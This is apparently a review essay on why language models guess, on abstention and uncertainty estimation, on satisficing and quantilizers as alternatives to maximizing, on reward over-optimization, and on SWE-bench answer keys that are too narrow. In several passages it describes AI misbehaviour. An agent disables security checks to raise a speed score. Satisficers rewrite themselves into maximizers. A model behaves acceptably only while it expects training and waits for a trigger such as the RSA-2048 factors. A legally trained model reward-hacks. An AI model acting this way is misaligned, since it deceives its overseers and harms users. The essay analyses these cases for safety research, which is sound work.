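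C. K. Chow studied this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of labeling it. He showed that the best policy is to reject an input when the most likely label isn't probable enough. Kalai and colleagues add that benchmarks should state the threshold in their instructions. A model can then adjust when it declines, and one model may score best at every threshold. When the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily scores best under some penalties, and one that declines readily scores best under others. They also want mainstream benchmarks to include these penalties, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

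Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models released in 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention any penalty.

| Model | Right answers | Right, with safeguard | Wrong answers | Wrong, with safeguard |
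|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard lowers every model's score on plain accuracy but raises it if scoring deducts 1 point per mistake. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard helped at every level, even zero, where the model used its second attempt to pick the better guess. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering, because knowing the penalty doesn't help a model that misjudges how often it is wrong.

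### Is the grading to blame?

The idea that scoring for accuracy rewards guessing predates 2025, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* observed. The bolder claim was that changing training and evaluation could fix the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) replies that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes without testing their effects separately. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, because the model knows about equally little in both cases but the honest reply differs.

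Like the benchmarks, other parts of training encourage models to answer rather than decline. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. Verifiable rewards have a similar effect. When Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident. A model with 98% confidence in nearly every answer will answer nearly everything, even at t = 0.9. To fix this, they had the model state its confidence after each answer and rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately. After this training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO.

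*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could look up a fixed list of facts, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. Both can be right because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, so "I don't know" would presumably count as a hallucination whenever an answer exists.

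### Penalties in multiple-choice tests

Schools have long experimented with such penalties. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend them for models. They note that the penalties are rare in human exams because they can cause stress, which they don't consider a problem for models. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared six schemes from education on 31 models, using 1,000 questions from each of three tests. The table shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models matched the ranking by accuracy on ARC, a test of grade-school science. A value of 1 means the rankings were identical. In the scoring rules, n is the number of options.

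| Scheme | Scoring | Match with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with instructions reworded | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.93 |
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/(n − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Confidence marking | 1 or 0 at low confidence, 2 or −2 at medium, 3 or −6 at high | 0.95 |
| Probabilities | Model gives each option a probability, and the score rewards accurate ones | 0.86 |
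| Answer until correct | More points for needing fewer attempts | 0.86 |
| Elimination | Share of wrong options ruled out, or 0 if the right one goes too | 0.80 |
| Elimination with penalty | 1/(n − 1) for each wrong option ruled out, −1 for the right one | 0.80 |

Negative marking changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did, and the threshold rule explains why. With four options, the penalty is 1/3, which corresponds to t = 0.25. If exactly one option is right, the most likely one always has at least a 25% chance, so a model with accurate probability estimates never gains by abstaining. The penalty removes the reward for blind guessing, but it would have to be much larger to make "I don't know" the better choice.

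GPT models rarely abstained under negative marking, while Cohere's Command-R+ abstained more than any other model on all three tests. Answering every question is a sound strategy under this scheme, so the GPT models' low abstention rate doesn't show that they were reckless.

Confidence marking leaves no reason to abstain, since a low-confidence guess loses no points. Under its scoring, a model should claim medium confidence when its chance of being right exceeds two-thirds and high confidence when it exceeds 80%. Elimination changes more, because it credits a model for narrowing four options to two. In the version with a penalty, a model should rule out any option whose chance of being right is below 1/n, where n is the number of options. The low matches on ARC should be read with some caution, because most of the models got at least 96% of its questions right, so a small change in score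 could move a model several places.

### When several right answers look like ignorance

To apply the threshold rule, a model needs to estimate its chance of being right. A common method is to sample several answers and treat disagreement among them as doubt. This can underestimate the model's chance of being right when a question has several right answers, though it makes sense when there is only one. Suppose a model asked for a primary color of light says "red", "green" and "blue" a third of the time each. It is never wrong, so it should answer at any threshold. But if its chance of being right is estimated by the share of the most common answer, the estimate is 33%, and the model would abstain at t = 0.75 and miss a point it was sure to earn.

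The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment has the same weakness. Two answers to the color question would differ two-thirds of the time, and the model would then abstain unless it recognized that both were right. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because each SimpleQA question has only one right answer. The safeguard could also let a model answer when it should abstain. A model that always answers "yellow" is perfectly consistent, and training that narrows a model's answers makes it look more certain by this measure, whether or not it has become more accurate.

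Researchers usually divide uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric, which comes from the task or the data. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model can know the answer and still vary among valid responses. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division too crude for language models. The aleatoric category does seem too broad, since it includes both unclear questions, which need clarifying, and open choices such as picking a color, which don't. Some studies, such as *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), avoid the issue by testing only on clear-cut questions, but their methods may fail on ordinary requests.

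In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse these methods work when a question has several right answers. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one is too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models. The scores below measure how well each method identifies the answers to reject, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The last column mixes vague questions with questions that have a single right answer.

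| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and vague mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (probability and similarity of meaning) | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings) | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

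All 16 methods did worse when several answers were right. Some of the drop may come from the questions, because those that accept several answers are often easier, so there are fewer mistakes to find. Performance dropped the most for stated confidence, which is surprising because that method doesn't compare samples. Goloburda and colleagues also cite work by Tomov and colleagues in which such methods became almost useless under aleatoric uncertainty.

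Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. A model asked for the capital of Georgia may assume one meaning and answer "Tbilisi" every time, which looks like certainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures ambiguity from a question's possible readings, not from the model's answers. This detected ambiguity better and took less compute. It also wouldn't flag the color question as ambiguous, since that question has only one reading.

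Estimating the chance that each answer is acceptable, separately from the others, helps distinguish ignorance from the existence of several right answers. For the color question, the chances for "red", "green" and "blue" are all 1, so they add up to 3. For the patient with abdominal pain, the chances of the possible diagnoses add up to 1, because only one can be true. A total well above 1 suggests several right answers, while low chances for every candidate suggest ignorance.

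Some evidence suggests that models could make these judgments. Goloburda and colleagues report that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the top answer falls but the total probability of all valid answers stays about the same. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on true-or-false statements. But the poor result for stated confidence is a reason for caution, because that method also has the model judge one answer at a time. Training may help. Ma and colleagues train a model's confidence partly on the share of its sampled answers that are correct, so three different right colors would count as full success if the answer key lists all three.

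### Four situations, four replies

A model might decline to answer in four quite different situations, and "I don't know" suits only one of them.

| Situation | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | A stranger's birthday | Admit it, look it up, or give a guess labeled as a guess |
| No option is acceptable | "Which is a color of the rainbow, brown or gray?" | Say that neither is |
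| Several answers are acceptable and nothing favors one | "Name a color of the rainbow" | Pick one, or offer several |
| The request is unclear | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | Ask what the user means, or answer both readings |

"Neither" is a confident and correct answer, so it should earn the full point, not the 0 for abstaining. A model should also earn the full point for saying that the evidence can't settle a question when that is true. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer in the key is that nobody can know.

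When several answers are acceptable, a model should give one of them even if nothing favors it over the others. Declining to choose is acceptable only when the choice belongs to the user, such as one between equally effective treatments with different side effects.

When a request is unclear, the best response depends on how much a clarifying question would inconvenience the user. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, the model can answer "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the state," which takes one line and is right either way. Other requests have too many possible answers to list. *AbstentionBench* gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model can explain the calculation, but it has to ask for the weight before naming a dose.

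### How well do models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that models shouldn't answer directly. They include questions that have no known answer, rest on false premises, involve outdated information, ask for opinions, leave out necessary facts or have an unclear intention. The benchmark counts a caveat or a partial answer as abstaining, so a model can pass a question of opinion by setting out several reasonable views.

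The study's 20 models, from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, did very well on some datasets but almost never abstained on others. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. They did worse even on math problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts, often inventing what was missing. They expressed doubts in their reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it.

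Training with verifiable rewards probably makes models less likely to abstain. If every training problem has an answer, a model is never rewarded for saying that a problem has none. In the Tulu 3 models, imitation and DPO improved abstention on most kinds of question, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reduced it. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

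Later models show that training can change this behavior a great deal. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 2.6% of questions, and the newer GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, with 20.6% right against 16.0%, but it also got 76.8% wrong, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 point and declining earns 0, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. Even GPT-5-mini would have scored slightly higher by declining every question, because it was right on only 43% of the questions it answered.

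### The cost of too much abstention

A model that always declines to answer is useless, even though it is never wrong. To find out whether a model abstains too much, a developer can ask it to guess and check how often the answers it was withholding are right. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that mistakes carried no penalty, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so the model had good reason to decline whenever an answer needs a better chance than that of being right. If 60% had been right, declining would still have been sensible for questions about drug doses, but not for trivia.

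*AbstentionBench* checks for needless abstention by including answerable questions. The models it tested were usually right to abstain when they did, so too little abstention was the bigger problem. But if a developer responds by raising the confidence threshold for answering, and measures confidence by agreement among sampled answers, most of the new abstentions will be on questions with many good answers. Requests for a book recommendation or a poem would get the lowest confidence scores because the samples would rarely match. Tests of abstention should therefore include many requests like "Name a color of the rainbow" and count "I don't know" as a wrong answer to them.

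## Does aiming for good enough avoid the dangers of aiming for the best?

Aiming for good enough avoids some of the dangers of aiming for the best, but only if the objective rules out extreme options as well as poor ones. Many satisficing objectives don't, because an extreme option usually meets a minimum standard too.

The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in 1956. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) contrasts maximizers, who search through many options for the best one, with satisficers, who stop at the first option that meets their standards. Satisficing saves people search time, and in AI it may avoid options that rank highest only because the training score overrates them.

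### Three ways to speed up a website

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to improve its website and scores each change by how fast the pages load.

| Action | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the images | 8 | 8 |
| Store ready-made copies of pages | 9 | 9 |
| Turn off the security checks | 30 | −20 |

The score leaves out security, so a maximizer turns off the security checks. Satisficing can take several forms, and they give different results here.

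All three actions score at least 7, so an agent that stops at the first option to reach that score takes whichever one it considers first. A person would probably think of the ordinary options first, but a program may not.

Capping the score at 7 makes all three actions worth the same, so the agent has no incentive either to turn off the security checks or to leave them on. Suppose that before training it compressed images 50% of the time, stored copies 49.9% of the time and turned off security 0.1% of the time. With the capped score and a KL penalty, these figures don't change. With the full score and beta at 1, turning off security becomes over two million times as likely as storing copies.

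A cap can also reduce the temptation to cheat. A comment on *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If pay depends only on whether the scores reach a pass mark, good teachers who expect their students to reach it have little reason to teach to the test, though weak teachers still do.

The company could instead maximize speed while requiring a minimum score on a separate security test. The agent would then store copies of pages. This works well if someone thought of security in advance and the test is reliable.

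A target range of 7 to 10 excludes the score of 30 that came from turning off the security checks, even if nobody thought of security. This protection relies on very high scores being more likely to be errors than moderate ones. If turning off the checks had scored 9, the range would have allowed it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) picks at random from the best options that a trusted source would produce. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer sorts these weighted actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and samples from that fraction.

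The method limits expected harm, for a simple reason:

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q.
2. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution.
3. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. If no action has negative harm, the total is at most 1/q times what it was.

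If a bad action has a probability of 0.001 under the trusted distribution and q is 0.1, the quantilizer takes it at most 1% of the time. The table applies this to the website, with the agent's old habits as the trusted distribution.

| q | Chance of turning off security | Average measured score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 9.0 | 8.9 |
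| 0.1 | 1% | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 30 | −20 |

The measured score rises all the way down the table, while the true value rises a little and then falls sharply. A developer who sees only the measured score can't tell where the true value peaks. But the limit on how often the quantilizer chooses the bad action holds however wrong the score is. If turning off security scored 30 million, the quantilizer would choose it no more often, whereas a policy trained with a KL penalty would choose it far more often.

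*When to use quantilization* restates two more of Taylor's results. First, if we know only the hidden harm's average under the trusted distribution, the worst case depends on the largest factor by which a method raises any action's probability. Second, quantilizing achieves the highest expected score for a given limit on that factor.

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. If some rare actions bring large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may stop taking them, and only plain imitation keeps the old average. Imitation is also better when the score barely distinguishes between actions, because departing from imitation adds risk for almost no gain.

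Repeated decisions weaken the protection. Over 100 independent decisions, sampling from the trusted distribution turns off security at least once about 10% of the time, while a quantilizer with q at 0.1 does so 63% of the time. If a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, quantilizing each step separately can make it 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing the whole plan at once limits the increase to a factor of 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as problems grow.

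### Can a satisficer turn into a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program may turn itself into a maximizer. If its target is an average of nine paperclips, for example, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach it, because a maximizer makes at least as many paperclips on average as a satisficer.

A commenter on the argument describes a case where a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, who aims for an average of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. She gets eight if she loses, and if she wins she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her average before the toss is 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for ten, which raises the average to 9.

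A satisficer whose current plan already meets the target has no need to change, but it has no reason to avoid changing either, so the result again depends on which option it considers first. Taking the effort of searching and calculating into account favors simple plans, but rewriting itself could be one of the simpler ones.

A stronger reply is to cap the value of each outcome instead of the average. A gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips produces ten on average, so it meets an average target of nine. If paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing, the gamble is almost worthless. But an agent with capped outcomes still maximizes the probability of reaching the cap. Armstrong notes that it might keep recounting its paperclips to be more certain that it has enough.

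Quantilizers have a better defense than satisficers against handing decisions to a maximizer. MIRI points out that doing so may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If a person would do so only once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000.

Another option is to penalize any excess over the target. Armstrong later developed a version of this in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, which considers an agent that must keep its expected score within a range. A maximizer would usually overshoot the range, so the agent has no general reason to become one.

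The same work gives an example in which no fixed strict ranking of the actions meets the target. Three actions score 0, 5 and 10, and the agent needs an average between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent picks one of the other two. Following a fixed strict ranking gives an average of about 1.7, 3.3, 6.7 or 8.3. The agent can succeed by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages 5 but makes its preferences circular. It can also wait to see which actions remain, take the 5 if possible, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10.

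As the coin toss shows, an agent can meet a target for its average score by mixing safe and harmful actions. In the website example, it can compress images ten times out of eleven and turn off the security checks the other time. Its measured score then averages exactly 10, which is within the range of 7 to 10. If it can also do nothing, for a score of 0, it can turn off the checks 30% of the time, do nothing the rest of the time, and still average 9, while the true value averages −6. To exclude such mixtures, a range has to apply to each action, or at least limit how much outcomes vary.

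### Keeping totals inside a region

Many tasks are judged on several measures, so their acceptable outcomes form a region instead of a range. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call such a region an aspiration set in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. In their example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. The region contains every combination of oranges, apples and cost that meets these conditions. Nobody has to decide how many apples an orange is worth, and buying an eleventh piece isn't an improvement.

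The region must be convex, which means that an average of any two points in it is also in it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Before acting, it finds a few reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the region. With two measures it needs three policies, whose totals form a triangle. Every point in the triangle is achievable by mixing the policies.
2. At each step, it picks a candidate action freely, for example one with few side effects. It shifts the region, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what is achievable after that action.
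3. If the shift is too large, it adds other actions that pull the other way, and it chooses at random among them with probabilities that keep the average inside the original region.
4. After the action, it adjusts the region again for the new situation and repeats the process.

Suppose there is a single measure and the target is 7 to 10. The agent picks an action that leaves only 9 to 20 achievable, so the algorithm shifts the target for that action up to 9 to 12. Another action leaves only 0 to 8 achievable, so the algorithm shifts its target down to 5 to 8. If the agent takes each action half the time, the average is between 7 and 10. If the algorithm also shrinks the targets, it can choose the preferred action more often.

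This keeps the expected totals inside the region if the agent's model of the world is correct and no situation can recur. The guarantee covers only averages, so Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the totals vary less. They also suggest avoiding actions that could make the environment very unpredictable or that differ greatly from a default policy. They advise against maximizing any of these safety criteria, because an error in a criterion would then recreate the original problem. Choosing somewhat randomly among adequate actions is safer, since a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

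A standard satisficer is a special case in which the region runs from a minimum up to the highest achievable total. As the region shrinks during a task, its upper end can fall below the maximum, so an agent that starts as a satisficer may later avoid extremes as well.

### Minimum standards for generated text

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to chatbots. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a minimum. It does this as the model writes, without further training.

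At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely next tokens and estimates the rewards that the finished answer would earn with each. It then adjusts each token's usual probability with the same formula as for the best policy under a KL penalty, using as the reward

helpfulness + weight × harmlessness.

The weight is zero if the answer would meet the minimum anyway and grows when it wouldn't. So at each step the method still adds two rewards, but the developer sets a minimum and the method calculates the weight.

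The researchers chose the minimum by generating 20 answers per prompt and scoring them with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 classified over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless. A minimum of −12 therefore seemed sufficient, though it still lets some harmful answers through.

The SITAlign experiments covered three pairs of goals, each with a model of about 7 billion parameters: helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humor, and summary quality with faithfulness to the source. For each pair, they set the minimum for the second goal at a level where answers won or tied against a baseline model's about half the time. They compared SITAlign with MOD, which maximizes a weighted sum of the two goals. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's in the harmlessness test and about 10% higher in the humor test.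 MOD did better on the second goal in every pair.

The two methods therefore made different trade-offs, and a different weight might have brought MOD's results closer to SITAlign's. The experiments that varied the minimum are more informative. As the minimum rose, harmlessness improved slightly and then leveled off, while helpfulness kept falling.

SITAlign's minimum also applies to an average. If two-thirds of the possible answers score −2 and the rest score −32, the average is −12, which meets the standard. The method also still maximizes helpfulness, so it doesn't protect against errors in the helpfulness score. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces that problem.

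### Learning from good-enough demonstrations

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, treat the people who teach a machine as satisficers. A beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may still consider the landing acceptable. The learner doesn't know the beginner's standard but can meet it by doing at least as well as the beginner on every measure that could matter, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation.

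Their method, MinSubFI, measures how far the learner is from beating a demonstration. For each cost, the shortfall is

the larger of 0 and slope × (learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1.

Suppose the slope is 1. The learner lands 2 meters from the pad and the demonstrator lands 4 meters from it, so the shortfall on distance is zero. On rotation, the learner's cost is 5 and the demonstrator's is 4, so the shortfall is 2, and training targets only rotation. Once the learner beats a demonstration by a margin on every cost, that demonstration no longer affects training, so poor demonstrations drop out early while better ones continue to guide the learner.

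The table compares MinSubFI with a version of T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations and then maximizes it. Both used the same costs, and the demonstrations came from a mediocre program. The acceptance figures measure how often the learner did at least as well as a demonstration on every cost, relative to how often a randomly chosen demonstration did.

| Task | Demonstrations' true score | T-REX | MinSubFI | T-REX's acceptance | MinSubFI's acceptance |
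|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 199 | 198 | 0 | 2.64 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 113 | 195 | 268 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 2,657 | 1,470 | 0 | 1.63 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,535 | 1,591 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 90 | 1,688 | 0 | 1.44 |

T-REX usually did well on the true score but neglected some costs. In tests, for example, it kept the pole upright with much more sideways movement than the demonstrations had. The demonstrator might not mind, since being at least as good on every cost is sufficient for acceptance but not necessary. Requiring it can also lower the score. On the hopping robot, T-REX scored almost twice as high as the more cautious method.

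Using data from human players, whose landings scored 173 on average, the main version of MinSubFI averaged 193, and every rival method scored below zero. Four other versions of MinSubFI averaged between −487 and 6, so success with human data depended heavily on the version.

### Training a model never to be unacceptable

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed separating acceptability from performance. A model should perform well on average but behave acceptably every time. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything useful. Developers can therefore require acceptable behavior in every case without making a hard task much harder.

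To enforce the standard, a second model, the adversary, searches for inputs that would make the first model behave unacceptably, and training penalizes the first model for that behavior. Some situations are impossible to construct in advance, so the adversary may describe one instead. An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is and how likely the first model is to misbehave in it.

Random testing can't establish such a standard without a very large number of checks. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and a model then passes m independent checks, the probability of at least one failure in the next n uses is n / (m + n + 1). To reduce this to 1% for a million uses, the model would have to pass about 99 million checks, all drawn from the same kinds of situation it will later face.

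Satisficing doesn't protect against a model that passes all the checks without sharing the aim behind them. Such a model might behave acceptably because it expects to be in training, and wait for a sign that training is over. One such sign would be the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The adversary can't put the factors into a test, but they may be published one day. The adversary and overseer would therefore need to examine how the model reaches its decisions as well as what it does.

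### When does stopping early help?

A developer can also settle for good enough by ending training early. This helps if further training would lead to over-optimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. In the best-known experiments, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, the true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model.

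*Critical-State RL* (2026) models this pattern simply. After an amount of training x, the measured score is 1 − e^(−x), which rises more and more slowly, and the true score is 0.15x lower. The true score peaks at x = −ln(0.15), or about 1.9, where a little more training would widen the gap between the scores as much as it raises the measured score. In a simulation, the true score reached 0.565 at step 10 and fell to 0.449 by step 60, while the measured score rose from 0.85 to 0.97. Stopping based on a noisy reading of the true score gave a true score of 0.560 on average. Stopping when the measured score seemed to level off gave 0.547, so even a crude rule avoided most of the loss.

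Not every faulty score produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an error that is the same for every answer. It doesn't change the ranking, so stopping early only makes the result worse. With other errors, the true reward may fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

A result by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, helps to predict the start of the curve. They express the change in true reward under the ideal policy as a covariance across the reference model's own answers. When the KL penalty is strong, the change is roughly

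(covariance of measured score and true value) / beta.

A little optimization helps if answers with higher measured scores also tend to be truly better. On the website, the covariance between measured score and true value is −0.36, because one terrible action outweighs the small advantage of storing copies over compressing images. Even slight optimization with a KL penalty therefore lowers the average true value. It falls from 8.5 to 8.3 with beta at 10, to 6.6 at 5 and to −19 at 2. The quantilizer with q at 0.5 raised the average slightly from the same starting point because it limits how much more likely the bad action can become.

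A developer could estimate this covariance before training by having people judge a sample of answers. But a sample of 100 would miss a one-in-a-thousand action about 90% of the time. Without that action, the covariance is +0.25, so training would look safe.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a real case where stopping training early might not have prevented a loss of accuracy. A model trained with GRPO on legal questions learned to sound more like a lawyer, with more citations and jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger test after training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its accuracy had begun to fall by the second checkpoint, and a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason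 to stop.

Improving the score can delay the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models brings the result closer to the ideal. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so a hundred models would leave about a tenth of the gap, but only if their errors cancel out on average. Averaging wouldn't help if every model failed to account for security. Retraining reward models on new human feedback also slows over-optimization, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes diminishing gains from each round. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the related case of sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Its method, HedgeTune, chooses how hard to optimize and beat the standard approach in the paper's tests.

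### The quality given up

An agent that rejects very high scores loses out when they are genuine. Suppose another change to the website scores 30 and really is worth 30. An agent that keeps to the range of 7 to 10 gives up at least 21 points by refusing it. If such scores are genuine with probability p and the true value is otherwise −20, accepting one is worth 50p − 20 on average, which beats a safe 9 when p is above 58%. Above that threshold, a maximizer does better on average, though a company that couldn't survive one security disaster should still refuse.

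The trade-off between safety and success is worst on tasks where ordinary attempts nearly always fail. If people solve a certain problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably. The bound then allows a million times the usual expected harm, which is hardly any protection. If a reliable program checks the solutions and the attempts themselves can do no damage, a developer can search for the best answer with much less risk. For a request like "Name a color of the rainbow", the first acceptable answer is as good as any other.

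## What do benchmarks measure when they accept only one answer?

A benchmark that accepts only one answer measures both how often a model succeeds and how closely its successes resemble the answer the benchmark's makers had in mind.

Grading against an answer key can produce two kinds of error. If the key for the rainbow prompt contains only "red", it marks "green" wrong, which is a false rejection. If the grading program looks for the letters "red" anywhere in the reply, it marks "infrared" and "not red" right, which is a false acceptance. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns about negations such as "not red" and about replies that list every possible answer so that one is bound to match.

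False rejections lower scores and can also rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose two models attempt 100 programming tasks. Model A usually solves a task the way the human programmer did, and model B usually finds another way. The tests accept every correct solution that resembles the programmer's, but only half of the other correct ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved the programmer's way | 50 | 20 |
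| Tasks solved another way | 10 | 50 |
| Total solved | 60 | 70 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 5 | 25 |
| Score | 55 | 45 |

Model B solves more tasks but scores 10 points lower. It falls behind once the tests reject more than a quarter of the unusual solutions. If the same share of each model's solutions were unusual, both scores would fall by the same proportion and model B would stay ahead. So an answer key that is much too strict can still rank models correctly if it rejects the same share of each model's correct solutions.

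### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Software repair is a good test case because most bugs can be fixed in more than one way. The best-known benchmark is SWE-bench, released in 2023, which draws its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading:

1. Each task pairs a problem that someone reported with the change that a human programmer made to resolve it. A change to code is called a patch, and the human one serves as the reference patch.
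2. The model sees the report and the code as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
3. The benchmark applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, to catch patches that break something else.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests mostly come from the programmer who wrote the reference patch, who has little reason to allow for other people's solutions. In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of programs ignores the types that programmers have declared, and the model has to make it show them. The reference patch does this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the report, so a patch that produces correct diagrams but names the function differently fails.

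Another task concerns a misleading error message in Astropy, a library for astronomers. The original test requires the exact wording of the new message in the reference patch, so it rejects any other clear message.

OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score on it had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI then audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task.

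They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of the reference patch. In 26, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for things that weren't in the report. For example, one human patch fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three, but the model's instructions described only one. The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

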